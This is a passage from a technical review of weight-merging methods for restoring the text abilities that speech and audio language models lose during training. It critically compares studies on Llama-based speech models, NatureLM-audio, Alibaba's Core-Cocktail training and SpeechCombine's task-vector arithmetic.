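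The repairs that act on a finished model usually did not raise its scores. The three merges and two LoRA scales produced 55 scores across the eleven measures, and only 18 were higher than the corresponding score with no repair. These results contradict Hsiao and colleagues' statement that all the strategies brought some improvement in almost all settings. Many of the differences are tiny, because a model that answers 3% of questions correctly has little room to show a change in either direction. The 0.3% for Trivia QA at LoRA scale 14 may be a misprint, because it is far from the neighbouring scores and from the 3.3% that the same model scored when it heard the questions.

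DARE scored lowest of the three merges on all three written question sets. Its score on LLaMA-Questions fell from 14.3% to 4.0%, even though it removed only 10% of the changes. This resembles the failure with the coding model, but the comparison is loose because the speech-tuned model was already performing so poorly. On IFEval, DARE scored highest of the repairs applied to a finished model, at 11.8% compared with 9.2% without repair.

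### How far the merges moved

The linear weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90 look like a mixture of four models, but three of the four contain the changes of earlier stages. It is clearer to write the merge as successive changes. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the movements made during recognition, synthesis and question answering, so that

θ₁ = θ₀ + d₁
θ₂ = θ₀ + d₁ + d₂
θ₃ = θ₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃

Every copy after the text original contains d₁, so d₁ enters the merge with a weight of 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.90. The other two follow in the same way:

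merged = θ₀ + 0.98 d₁ + 0.95 d₂ + 0.90 d₃

The merge keeps 98% of the movement from speech recognition, 95% of the movement from speech synthesis, the stage in which the model's written ability fell most, and 90% of the movement from question answering. The text original contributes 2% to the merge. This corresponds to a merge weight α between 0.90 and 0.98, far from the default of 0.5 that Wortsman and colleagues suggested.

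In the quadratic example with one weight, a fraction α² of the text loss remains after merging, so a merge at 0.95 would leave about 90% of the damage. Recovering a few points out of 55 is consistent with that. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether averaging with a text original can repair a speech model, because the merge moved the weights only 5% of the way back to the original.

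The TIES and DARE merges returned even less. For these, the team gave θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ weights of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 and used θ₀ only as the point from which to measure changes. The three weights add up to 1, which leaves no share for the text original. Leaving aside the trimming and dropping, the same arithmetic gives

merged = θ₀ + 1.00 d₁ + 0.96 d₂ + 0.90 d₃

Both methods also ran at a density of 0.9, which keeps 90% of the changes. For TIES, that means resetting the smallest tenth, which matter least. The vote also has little effect. If the weights multiply the changes before the vote, which the paper doesn't specify, the earlier copies can outvote θ₃ only where their changes are on average more than nine times as large as its own. Most of the changes already point the same way because the copies come from one training run. DARE removes a random tenth of the changes and enlarges the rest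 by 11%, which keeps the average movement away from the text original the same but adds some noise. Neither merge therefore tests a return to the text model.

Lowering the LoRA scale interpolates the LoRA-trained weights towards the text original. Reducing it from 16 to 15 or 14 corresponds to α = 0.94 or α = 0.875. The reduction to 14 is the study's largest move towards the original, but it changes only the LoRA-trained matrices. The embeddings, the output heads and the last five self-attention layers kept their speech-trained weights.

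### Merging on top of replay

Hsiao and colleagues also applied each repair to their replay-trained model. They report in their abstract "further gains" from combining replay with the other methods, but only some of the scores support this. The table shows averages over the three question sets, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | T2T | S2T | S2S | IFEval, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
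| Replay only | 62.6 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| Replay + linear merge | 64.4 | 26.7 | 8.5 | 50.3 |
| Replay + TIES | 63.2 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 50.1 |
| Replay + DARE | 62.1 | 24.2 | 7.5 | 43.8 |
| Replay + LoRA scale 15 | 63.9 | 34.3 | 16.0 | 43.7 |
| Replay + LoRA scale 14 | 63.5 | 34.5 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

The linear merge raised all five written scores by one to three and a half points. The LLaMA-Questions score rose from 66.3% to 68.0%. Every score on that set is a multiple of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 questions, so the gain would be five questions. IFEval scores also look noisy. As the LoRA scale went from 16 to 15 to 14, the score fell from 47.5% to 43.7% and then rose to 49.0%. A smooth change in the weights should not produce such a dip, so differences of three or four points on this test don't mean much. The linear merge probably does improve written scores, since all five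 rose, but the gains are small.

The speech losses are much larger. On LLaMA-Questions, the linear merge cut the S2S score from 28.7% to 16.7%, a loss of about 36 questions out of 300. The S2S score also fell from 9.1% to 3.6% on WebQuestions and from 11.1% to 5.2% on Trivia QA. S2T scores were less affected but still dropped by five to nine points on each set. All three merge methods lowered all six speech scores.

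The claim of further gains holds for the LoRA scales, which raised S2T on all three sets by at most 2.4 points, but for merging it holds only in writing. The body of the paper is more careful than its abstract. It says that the mixed strategies improve S2T "in some cases", that lowering the LoRA scale is more robust than merging, and that only replay holds up in S2S. For a speaking assistant, merging is a net loss, because it adds about two points in writing but loses half of the spoken accuracy.

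This drop is surprisingly large. In the one-weight example, the speech loss is at its minimum when training ends, and the curve there is flat, so a step back of 5% or 10% barely raises the loss. Here, it halved the S2S score. One explanation is that speech training had not reached the minimum, which is quite plausible after a single pass through the question-answering data. Another is that the model has to recognise the question, find the answer and then produce many speech tokens in a row that Whisper can transcribe correctly, so a small rise in the error rate per token can ruin many answers. The scores fit the second explanation, since the merge lowered the S2T average by about a fifth and the S2S average by about half.

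Lowering the LoRA scale to 14 removed 12.5% of the LoRA changes and left the S2S score on LLaMA-Questions at exactly 28.7%. The linear merge removed only 2% to 10% of each training stage's weight changes, but the score fell twelve points. The damage may have come from weights that the merge changed and LoRA scaling leaves alone, including the output heads that choose between text and speech tokens. Alternatively, the LoRA changes may have been small next to those in the fully trained weights, or the merge may have hurt because it pulled the model towards θ₁ and θ₂, which had never learned to answer spoken questions. The experiments don't separate these explanations. It is also unclear how the merge treated the rows for the 10,000 speech tokens, which have no trained values in θ₀ to return to.

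### An animal-sound model merged across the whole range

Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) present the contrasting case, NatureLM-audio, as the first audio-language foundation model for bioacoustics, the study of animal sound. It uses the other design for speech and audio models, in which an audio encoder and a Q-Former turn a recording into vectors for a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which replies only in text. The developers, at the Earth Species Project, trained it to name species, detect whether a species is present, tell songs from calls and write captions, with some music and human speech mixed in. The largest source was 10,416 hours of recordings from Xeno-canto, an archive of wildlife sounds. They changed Llama only through LoRA, over about two million training steps.

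Marincione and colleagues found that the model had become rigid. When they asked for either an animal's common name or its scientific name, it was right 60% to 80% of the time on two sets of recordings, Watkins (marine mammals) and CBI (birds). When they asked for both names in one prompt, accuracy fell to 6% on Watkins and 12% on CBI. The model could often give both names when asked for them separately. In one example, it gave each name correctly on request but ended up describing courtship behaviour when the prompt asked for both.

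A separate test showed the same rigidity. Robinson and colleagues had reported that the model could tell whether a recording contained more than one zebra finch, a task it was not trained on, with 66% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When Marincione and colleagues reversed the order of the two options in the prompt or removed them, accuracy dropped to 52%.

To fix this, they interpolated the language model's weights with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying α from 0 to 1. Because all of the changes to the language model were in the LoRA weights, they could do this exactly by lowering the LoRA scale. They left the trained audio encoder and Q-Former unchanged.

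Accuracy on the two-name prompt rose from 6% to 45% on Watkins and from 12% to 63% on CBI when α was about 0.7. Accuracy fell sharply again when α was below 0.5, because the language model had lost too much of what it had learned about animal sounds.

They then tested the models on recordings of animals from families that were absent from the training data. The prompt asked the model to choose from a list of all 40 possible species. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 for NatureLM-audio to 0.28 for the merged model. The paper describes this as a 200% improvement and a new state of the art. The score did triple, but it started near zero, and the test used 425 recordings. Older scores on the benchmark are not comparable because the original version gave no list of species to choose from.

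Marincione and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test with only the two most common animals in the set, a songbird and a porpoise, and sorted the errors by type. For α between 0.6 and 1, the model seldom confused the two, and its typical mistake was to name a third animal that the prompt hadn't offered. These answers disappeared as α fell, and the best result came at about 0.4. At lower values, the model began to mix up the two animals or decline to answer. The merge had repaired the language model's ability to keep to the options in the prompt, since the audio side had been separating the sounds well all along.

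Lack of practice with lists does not explain this failure. Robinson and colleagues had trained NatureLM-audio on prompts that listed candidate species, with up to 35 wrong names alongside the right one. A list of two is well within that range, yet the model still gave answers that were not on it.

Accuracy on the single-name prompts, which the model was trained on, fell steadily as α went down. Marincione and colleagues say that the merge preserves most of this accuracy, but they show the loss only in plots, without giving a figure. They recommend α between 0.4 and 0.6 as a good balance but note that the best value depends on the task. In their results, performance peaked at an α of about 0.7 for two-name prompts and about 0.4 for the pair of animals. They do not describe using separate data to choose α, so the scores at these peaks may be slightly inflated.

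At low α, the merged model tended to answer in a full sentence, as Llama does, and a strict comparison with the species name would have counted that answer as wrong. The researchers therefore removed the standard opening before comparing. That is reasonable, but the size of the measured gain depends partly on such choices. Merging also did not provide every general ability. Giving the merged model one or five example recordings per species in the prompt did not consistently improve its results at any α, which is unsurprising because neither parent had trained on prompts with several recordings.

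NatureLM-audio's developers have since confirmed that it is narrow, but they addressed this with more training instead of merging. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of broader tasks, such as counting calls, locating them in time and measuring their pitch. Existing animal-sound models did well on the familiar kinds of task but poorly on these. The developers then fine-tuned NatureLM-audio on parts of a new set of 44 million pairs of audio and text, and its performance rose in every group of tasks. Merging with Llama can restore the model's attention to the prompt, but it could not have replaced this training because Llama never learned to measure pitch.

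### Why one merge worked and the other didn't

The most obvious difference between the studies is how much of the change to the language model they removed. In the animal study, Marincione and colleagues got their best results by removing 30% to 60%. The speech study never removed more than 12.5%, and only from some of the weights, so its results don't rule out a better outcome at α = 0.5 (50% removed), at least for written questions.

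The two models had also lost different things. NatureLM-audio could still name most animals when asked in the familiar way, so it had kept the knowledge, and the damage was in how it read prompts. The speech-tuned Llama failed at written and spoken questions of every kind, which is a broader and perhaps deeper loss. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) traces the loss of text ability in speech models to a shift in which parameters matter most. If that account is right, moving all the weights a few per cent back toward the text original would barely reverse the shift. Undoing it would take a large move, or one aimed at the affected parameters.

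The tests also differ, so the animal study provides only limited evidence about written ability. Every test that Marincione and colleagues ran includes a recording and asks for a written reply, so in this report's terms they are all S2T. They did not run IFEval or ask written factual questions. A merged NatureLM-audio that follows a two-part request about a whale call has regained some flexibility, but it is unknown how much of Llama's general skill it also regained. Hsiao and colleagues measured written ability directly and found almost no recovery, but their merge could hardly have produced more.

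The output format is the difference most likely to still matter in a fairer comparison. NatureLM-audio writes its answers with Llama's own vocabulary and output head, so a step towards Llama moves it towards a model that is very good at producing text. The speech model has to choose between words and 10,000 speech tokens that the text original doesn't have, so moving it towards the text original helps it produce text but hurts its speech. A step too small to improve the written scores much cut the S2S scores by about half. This suggests that the useful range of α for a model that speaks could be very narrow, or empty if one α is used for all of the weights.

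A sweep would settle much of this without any further training. With the checkpoints from National Taiwan University, one could mix only θ₃ and θ₀, varying α from 1 to 0 as the animal study did. A second sweep could lower only the LoRA scale, to well below 14. The replay model looks like the better candidate for this second sweep. Lowering its scale by two steps left S2S accuracy almost unchanged on LLaMA-Questions and Trivia QA, though accuracy on WebQuestions fell from 9.1% to 6.9%, so it may be possible to lower the scale further before speech performance drops sharply.

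## Merging midway and then training on

Developers can merge a speech model with its text original partway through training and let later training repair whatever the merge breaks. Speech researchers at Alibaba call their version Core-Cocktail training. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* describes it in most detail and uses a merge weight of α = 0.5, which moves the model much further back toward the text original than the few per cent that Hsiao and colleagues tried. Three generations of Alibaba's models have used the procedure, and the later ones score very well on spoken questions, but no published experiment separates the effect of the merge from that of the rest of the training.

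### Core-Cocktail training step by step

In Fun-Audio-Chat, a shared language model feeds two separate output networks. A text head predicts words, and a speech head generates speech tokens, five for each step of the language model. The team built the model in four steps:

1. **Pre-alignment.** The team freezes the language model and trains the parts around it (the Whisper encoder, the adapter and the speech head) on a large set of paired speech and text.
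2. **Stage 1.** It trains the language model, both heads, the encoder and the adapter together. The learning rate starts at 10⁻⁴, which is high for a finished model, and falls to 10⁻⁵ along a cosine curve.
3. **Merge.** It averages the language model with the original pre-trained one at α = 0.5.
4. **Stage 2.** It trains the merged model in full, with the learning rate falling from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

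The model then goes through preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two responses. Because this training comes after the merge, the merge does not dilute its changes.

The merge formula in the *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* covers the multimodal language model, so the encoder and adapter presumably keep their stage 1 weights. The team counts the speech head as part of the multimodal language model, but the text original has no speech head to average it with, and the report doesn't explain how the merge treated it. The team could have copied the head unchanged from stage 1 or averaged it with the pre-alignment copy, which had learned to produce speech tokens while the language model stayed unchanged.

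The text and speech heads make separate predictions at every step, so merging can't shift probability from speech tokens to words, as it might in the National Taiwan University model, which has a single output head.

### Why further training can repair a merge

The earlier single-weight example gives no reason to expect a lasting benefit from merging midway. Speech training moves w from 0 to 1, a merge at α = 0.5 returns it to 0.5, and further speech training moves it to 1 again, where the text loss is as high as before. Stopping the second round of training early would help, but the developer could have stopped the first round early instead of merging.

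A second weight changes this. Suppose that the speech output is the product of a backbone weight b and a speech-head weight h, both of which start at 1. Speech requires b × h = 2, while the text task needs b to stay at 1 and has the loss (b − 1)². Training on speech alone, in very small steps, then gives these values:

| Step | b | h | Speech output (target 2) | Text loss, relative to stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
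| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| After stage 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 100% |
| After merging b at α = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 25% |
| After stage 2 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 2.00 | 60% |

The merge moves b back and leaves h unchanged, because h has no counterpart in the text original. Stage 2 then raises both weights until speech recovers completely. The head now produces part of the speech output that the backbone produced after stage 1, so 40% of the text loss is permanently removed. If the merge returns b all the way to 1 (α = 0), stage 2 ends with b at 1.25 and only 36% of the text loss remaining, but it has more speech ability to relearn.

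The benefit therefore depends on the model having more than one way to get speech right. Real models have many, because the encoder, adapter and speech head can all adapt to a language model that has moved back towards its original. The example also leaves out text data in stage 2, which would hold the backbone in place.

The low learning rate limits how far stage 2 can undo the merge. The rate averages 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ over the cosine curve in stage 1 and 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ in stage 2, so in the same number of steps, stage 2 could move the weights about a tenth as far. Fun-Audio-Chat's developers intend stage 1 to move the weights quickly into a region suited to speech, and stage 2 to make careful corrections there.

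### LM-Cocktail: the merge without the second stage

The merge step comes from research on text models. In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat on each of nine tasks. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original, using α = 0.5 by default, without further training. They tested every model on the task it was trained on and 29 others.

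Fine-tuning lowered the average score on the other tasks in only four of the nine cases. The table shows those four, in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Trained task, before merge | Trained task, after merge | Other tasks, original Llama | Other tasks, fine-tuned | Other tasks, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4 | 94.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| CommonGen | 39.2 | 41.2 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 50.9 |
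| SST2 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 46.0 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| MRPC | 85.8 | 73.8 | 47.1 | 36.5 | 39.6 |

Merging raised the average score on the other tasks in all nine cases and the score on the trained task in seven. The worst case was MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Merging lowered the score on the trained task by 12 points and recovered less than a third of the loss on the other tasks. So a merge at the halfway point can do poorly on both the trained task and the others, even when both merged models are text models from the same family.

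Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the eight models fine-tuned on the other tasks to the merge. They weighted each of these models by its loss on five held-back examples of the target task, so a model that does badly there gets little weight. The resulting MRPC model scored 80.9% on MRPC and 42.8% on the other tasks. Both scores were higher than the simple merge's, but still lower than the fine-tuned model's on MRPC and Llama's on the other tasks.

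This study does isolate the effect of merging, since the same fine-tuned model was scored before and after the merge, and a further experiment varied α from 0 to 1. However, every task used text for both input and output, so the results may not carry over to speech.

### DrVoice reset the language model instead of averaging it

*DrVoice* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added the second stage of training. The name Core-Cocktail first appeared in the paper's October 2025 revision. The main model starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruct model, a type that Du and colleagues criticise as a partner for merging. Stage 1 uses the same learning rates as Fun-Audio-Chat, and in stage 2 the learning rate falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

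Surprisingly, Tan and colleagues set the merge weight α to 0, to preserve as much of the text model as possible. In their formula, α is again the speech-tuned model's share, so the merge simply returns the language model to its original weights. What the model learned in stage 1 can survive only in parts that the text original lacks, such as the encoder, the adapter and the speech head. Read literally, the procedure uses stage 1 to train those parts, discards the changes to the language model, and then trains everything again at a lower learning rate.

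Their evidence for the strategy comes from VoiceBench, a set of seven tests covering knowledge, instruction following, open-ended requests and refusals. The overall score is the average of the seven test scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Mode | VoiceBench average | Factual questions (SD-QA) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untouched | T2T | 81.9 | 76.1 | 65.5 |
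| Same model, trained only on the written text of the speech data | T2T | 81.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Speech model after stage 1 | S2T | 70.2 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| Speech model after stage 2 | S2T | 74.7 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Speech model after stage 2, with added speech recognition data | S2T | 76.0 | 68.5 | 59.3 |

Tan and colleagues treat the fall from 81.8 to 70.2 as damage from the high learning rate, and the rise to 74.7 as proof that the strategy reverses it. But the text model received the questions as text, while the speech model received them as audio. A speech model that had forgotten nothing could still score lower for lack of practice with sound, which is the misalignment that Cuervo and colleagues measured. Tan and colleagues report no written test of the 7-billion-parameter speech model alongside these scores, so the scores don't measure how much text ability it lost or regained.

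The second comparison has no control model that went from stage 1 to stage 2 without the reset, so the extra training in stage 2 might explain the 4.5-point gain by itself. Tan and colleagues ran several ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), including ones without the continuous encoder or the speech head, but they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained in a single stage and was never merged.

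Other experiments in the paper suggest that the choice of data mattered at least as much. The finished speech model averaged 66.9 on VoiceBench with the first in-house dataset and 74.7 with the best mixture, a larger gain than the one from stage 1 to stage 2. Even training the text model on only the written content of the first dataset cut the written average from 81.9 to 69.3.

A low learning rate doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting either. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13 public text datasets, one at a time, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the starting rate of Fun-Audio-Chat's second stage. The model's written VoiceBench average fell in every case, to between 69.6 and 78.5. The largest dataset, with 2.4 billion tokens, did the most damage, lowering IFEval from 65.5% to 48.8%. A filtered dataset about an eighth of that size barely changed IFEval, at 64.8%. So the second stage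 avoids this forgetting only if its data are close to what the text model already does well, and training on poor data could undo what the merge recovered.

### Fun-Audio-Chat averages at one half

Fun-Audio-Chat is the first of these speech models whose published recipe averages the two sets of weights. Its developers moved α from 0 to 0.5, the default in LM-Cocktail, and don't report a comparison between the two values. They say the strategy reduces catastrophic forgetting in both their models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

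The 8-billion-parameter model followed 78.5% of the spoken IFEval instructions, against 66.5% for the best of six rival speech models of similar size. It averaged 59.6 on four sets of questions with spoken answers, against 55.5 for the best rival. The larger model scored 77.3% on IFEval and 62.1 on the spoken answers. The smaller model's speech was intelligible: when Whisper transcribed its spoken answers to LLaMA-Questions, 4.3% of the words differed from the text the model had generated alongside them. A model merged at α = 0.5 can therefore still produce good speech after enough further training, though there is no score for its speech immediately after the merge.

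These scores are weak evidence of what the merge contributed, because Fun-Audio-Chat differs from DrVoice in almost everything. It has a newer backbone, millions of hours of training data instead of roughly 156,000, a lower rate in stage 2 and a round of preference training. According to the *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report*, the training data also include in-house text. If some of that text resembles the instructions the backbone originally learned from, training on it is a form of experience replay, which alone recovered most of the lost knowledge in the National Taiwan University model.

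The evaluation also reports IFEval scores only for spoken instructions, and the tables include no T2T scores or scores for the text backbones. A model could follow spoken instructions well because it kept its old ability, or because it learned from the large amount of spoken instruction data in its training. Only comparing it with its backbone on the written test would distinguish the two.

### Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime merges before it teaches instructions

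The newest system in the line merges at a different point. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, a September 2026 report from Alibaba's Token Foundry, describes a model that takes in speech and produces a text reply, which a separate voice renderer then speaks. Because the language model doesn't have to produce speech tokens, merging can't directly damage the system's speech output.

The merge comes after extensive audio training. The developers first train an encoder on speech, connect it to a pre-trained Qwen text model through an adapter, and train the adapter and the language model to link sound with text. They then train further on cleaner and more balanced data. Post-training begins with what the report calls Core-Cocktail supervised fine-tuning, which first "re-anchors" the shared language parameters by bringing them back towards the source text model, then trains the model on a mixture of audio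 and text instructions.

Fun-Audio-Chat used the merge to recover abilities a model had lost during instruction training at a high learning rate, whereas here the merge prepares a model for instruction training. The description of this stage doesn't give the merge weight or learning rates, so it isn't clear how far the parameters move back.

The next step, on-policy distillation, addresses the same problem without changing the text model's weights. It trains a model, called the student, on its own answers. The student receives a question as audio and generates an answer token by token. A text teacher receives the same question in writing, along with the student's answer so far, and outputs its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A frozen copy of the student, saved at the start of the stage, receives the original audio and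 also supplies probabilities, which keeps the student's use of sound from drifting.

Cuervo and colleagues trained speech models in a similar way, to imitate their text backbones, and the models lost no accuracy on text on average. Distillation could therefore restore a good deal of text ability even if the merge had no effect. After this distillation, the developers use reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as empathy and acoustic scenes, distil them back into the main model, and add a separate stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with tools.

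Unlike its predecessors, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports results on a written test. On MultiChallenge, which measures whether a model follows instructions over several turns of a conversation, the model scored 53.9, compared with 52.4 for the previous release and 44.3 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. On Audio MultiChallenge, the spoken counterpart, the score rose from 47.1% to 52.2% between the two releases. The comparison includes four voice systems but not the source text model, so it can't show how much of that model's written ability survived. The report warns that its comparisons between releases "do not isolate individual training components", which also applies to its safety tests.

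### The experiment that would isolate the merge

The table lists the published settings and each model's average scores on two collections of spoken questions with written answers. The Qwen system's averages cover only the parts its developers ran, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Merge weight α | Training after the merge | OpenAudioBench, S2T | VoiceBench, S2T | Written test of the finished model |
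|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrVoice, 7B | 0 | Low-rate fine-tuning | 69.2 | 76.0 | None |
| Fun-Audio-Chat, 8B | 0.5 | Low-rate fine-tuning, preference training | 76.6 | 83.2 | None |
| Fun-Audio-Chat, 30B | 0.5 | Same as above | 80.6 | 85.6 | None |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | Not given | Fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 92.7 | MultiChallenge, 53.9 |

Scores rise with each generation, but so do the quality of the backbone, the amount of data and the number of training stages. The rise in scores therefore doesn't show whether the merge helps a lot or slightly, or whether later training makes it irrelevant.

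A fair test would start from a single checkpoint saved at the end of stage 1. The developers would run stage 2 from it three times, once with no merge (α = 1), once after averaging (α = 0.5) and once after a full reset (α = 0), using the same data, learning rates and number of steps. They would test each model before and after stage 2, in T2T, S2T and, if it produces speech, S2S. A fourth run, a single long stage with the same total number of steps, would show whether two stages are needed.

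The extra computing is modest for a company that trains such models. DrVoice's whole post-training took about 45 hours on 64 graphics processors, and each extra run would repeat only its second stage. Outsiders can't easily try this method on Fun-Audio-Chat because they would need the in-house data and the checkpoint from the end of stage 1.

In the two-weight example, all three runs would restore speech completely and differ only in how much text ability they keep. Real runs could go differently because stage 1 trains every weight of the language model at a high learning rate. The weights may end up far from their original values, where interpolating between the two models is least reliable. A merged model that performs poorly could still be a good starting point, because stage 2 only needs a good solution to be nearby. But it could also be a worse starting point than the original text model,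 in which case DrVoice's reset would work better. The published scores don't show which is the better starting point.

### Averaging checkpoints without the text original

Some speech developers merge at the end of training and leave out the text model. Step-Audio-AQAA (2025), a model from the Chinese company StepFun that answers spoken questions in speech, is a weighted average of two checkpoints from its supervised training and one from its preference training, in the ratio 5:5:1.

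The shares are therefore 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11. Suppose that each checkpoint continued from the one before, and call the first supervised checkpoint θ₁, the change in the second round of supervised training d, and the change in preference training p. The three checkpoints are then θ₁, θ₁ + d and θ₁ + d + p, and the average is

merged = θ₁ + (6/11) d + (1/11) p

The merge keeps about 55% of the second supervised round and 9% of the preference update. The 9% figure is the same whichever supervised checkpoint the preference training started from, because only one of the three models contains the preference update.

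Moving 9% of the way can bring more than 9% of the benefit. In the quadratic one-weight example, a model that covers a fraction α of the way to its goal still has (1 − α)² of the original loss. At α = 1/11 that leaves 83%, so the merged model would get about 17% of the gain from preference training. Settling for such a small gain would make sense if preference training improved the answers but harmed something the supervised checkpoints did well, such as clear speech. A developer who wanted most of the preference gain would have to give the third checkpoint a much larger share.

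This merge can't restore what the model lost at the start of its speech training. All three checkpoints contain θ₁, so the merged model keeps the full change from the text original to θ₁, just as the TIES and DARE merges of Hsiao and colleagues kept all of the change from speech recognition. Averaging later checkpoints smooths out the end of training. The merge in Core-Cocktail shrinks the change since the text original, and the updates from later stages stay at full size.

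### Merging more than once

If one merge midway through training helps, a developer might repeat it. Suppose that each round of speech training moves the weights one unit further from the text original, always in the same direction. After ten rounds without merging, the weights are ten units away. With a merge at α = 0.5 after every round, the distance after each merge is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and it never exceeds one unit however long training continues. A single merge at α = 0.1 after all ten rounds would also leave the weights one unit away, but no training would follow, so the encoder, adapter and speech head could not adapt to the changed language model.

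The drawback of a fixed α is that it pulls back a model that has hardly moved by the same proportion as one that has drifted far. ORBIT, a method from outside speech research, merges repeatedly during training and bases each merge on the model's distance from the original. Because merging at α multiplies that distance by α, a rule of this kind can bring a model from distance D back to a limit R by setting α = R/D. With a limit of one unit, a model four units away gets α = 0.25, and a model already within the limit needs no merge.

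The limit would need retuning for speech, because a backbone that has never processed sound probably has to move further than one learning another text task. A limit that protects text ability might therefore also stop the model from learning to listen or speak. Distance is also a crude measure of damage, since two changes of equal size can affect text ability very differently. A developer would still have to check written and spoken scores after each merge and adjust α or the limit R when either score falls.

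## Adding the text model's instruction tuning to a speech-trained base model

To keep speech training from damaging the abilities a model gains from instruction tuning, Du and colleagues trained the base version of a text model on speech first, then added the weight difference between its instruct and base versions. The resulting model, SpeechCombine, never trained on spoken instructions, yet it answers spoken questions about as well as models trained on a hundred times more audio. But it doesn't fully keep its text original's abilities, and some of its scores depend on help from outside the weights.

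### Chat Vector: moving instruction tuning into another language

The recipe comes from work on text models in new languages. A developer who wants a Chinese assistant usually trains an English base model further on Chinese text, then repeats the instruction tuning and preference training in Chinese. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, replaced the repetition with simple arithmetic:

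chat vector = Llama 2 chat model − Llama 2 base model
new model = Chinese-trained base model + chat vector

The chat vector is an instruction vector that also carries Llama 2's preference training, including its refusals.

Researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and compared four ways of turning it into an assistant. Some of these methods included fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with responses written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then graded each assistant's answers to 80 questions on a scale of 0 to 10.

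| Route | Score | Score with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 |
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 |

The last two routes use the same Chinese data in the same order. They differ only in whether Llama 2's chat training comes before the Chinese training or is added afterwards as a vector. Adding it afterwards scored about one point higher and gave fewer unsafe answers on 200 prompts about crime (2.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model that started from the chat version). In one conversation, the user asked both models to remember the words "lightning bolt", and only the one with the added vector did.

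With another Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA, adding the vector also made the model reply in English, and it answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed the language but cut the score for answer quality from 7.07 to 4.61. Halving worked well only on a model that had already been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. An instruction vector therefore carries over the way its source model responds, which matters for speech because a text model responds only in text.

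The other difficulty is that speech tokens change the model's vocabulary, and the instruction vector has no values for them. Huang and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when they applied the method to Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral-7B with a vocabulary of a different size. They left the embeddings and the output head out of the addition and halved the vector. The result still scored 7.77, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version.

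### SpeechCombine's arithmetic

Du and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model on about 30,000 hours of speech, using only next-token prediction and LoRA with rank 64 and scale 16. They then combined three sets of weights:

merged = base + λ × speech vector + instruction vector

with λ = 0.85. The instruction vector is the instruct model minus the base model, so the base model cancels out:

merged = instruct + λ × speech vector

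Loading the speech LoRA onto the instruct model and lowering the LoRA's scale from 16 to 13.6 therefore produces the merged model. The rows for the added speech tokens presumably stay unchanged.

The second formula looks almost the same as averaging a speech-tuned instruct model with its original, since both merges give the instruct model plus a fraction of a speech vector. They differ only in whether the speech training started from the base model or the instruct model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls the second formula's operation "grafting" and uses it to change a finished model's beliefs. It trains an update to the base model on synthetic documents, then adds that update to the instruct model.

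SpeechCombine is exactly the instruct model at λ = 0 and a full sum of two task vectors at λ = 1. The full sum has the same risk as other sums of task vectors.

### Why the starting point might matter

Du and colleagues argue that speech training must start from the base model. They reason that the instruction vector fits the base model's knowledge, so it should still work on a speech-trained model that has stayed close to the base. In their view, starting from the instruct model destroys the separation between knowledge and skill that makes it possible to add the vector.

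To see how this could work, suppose one weight holds speech ability and another holds the habit of replying to a request rather than continuing it. Speech pre-training on audiobooks rewards continuing, so it pushes the reply weight towards 0, whatever its starting value.

| Model | Speech weight | Reply weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct | 0 | 1 |
| Base after speech training | 1 | 0 |
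| Instruct after speech training | 1 | 0 |
| Instruct + 0.85 × speech vector from base | 0.85 | 1 |
| Instruct + 0.85 × speech vector from instruct | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The base model was not tuned to reply to instructions, so speech training cannot remove that tendency, and the resulting speech vector changes only the speech weight. The instruct model loses some of its tendency to reply during speech training, so its speech vector includes that loss. Scaling this vector to 0.85 keeps 85% of the loss.

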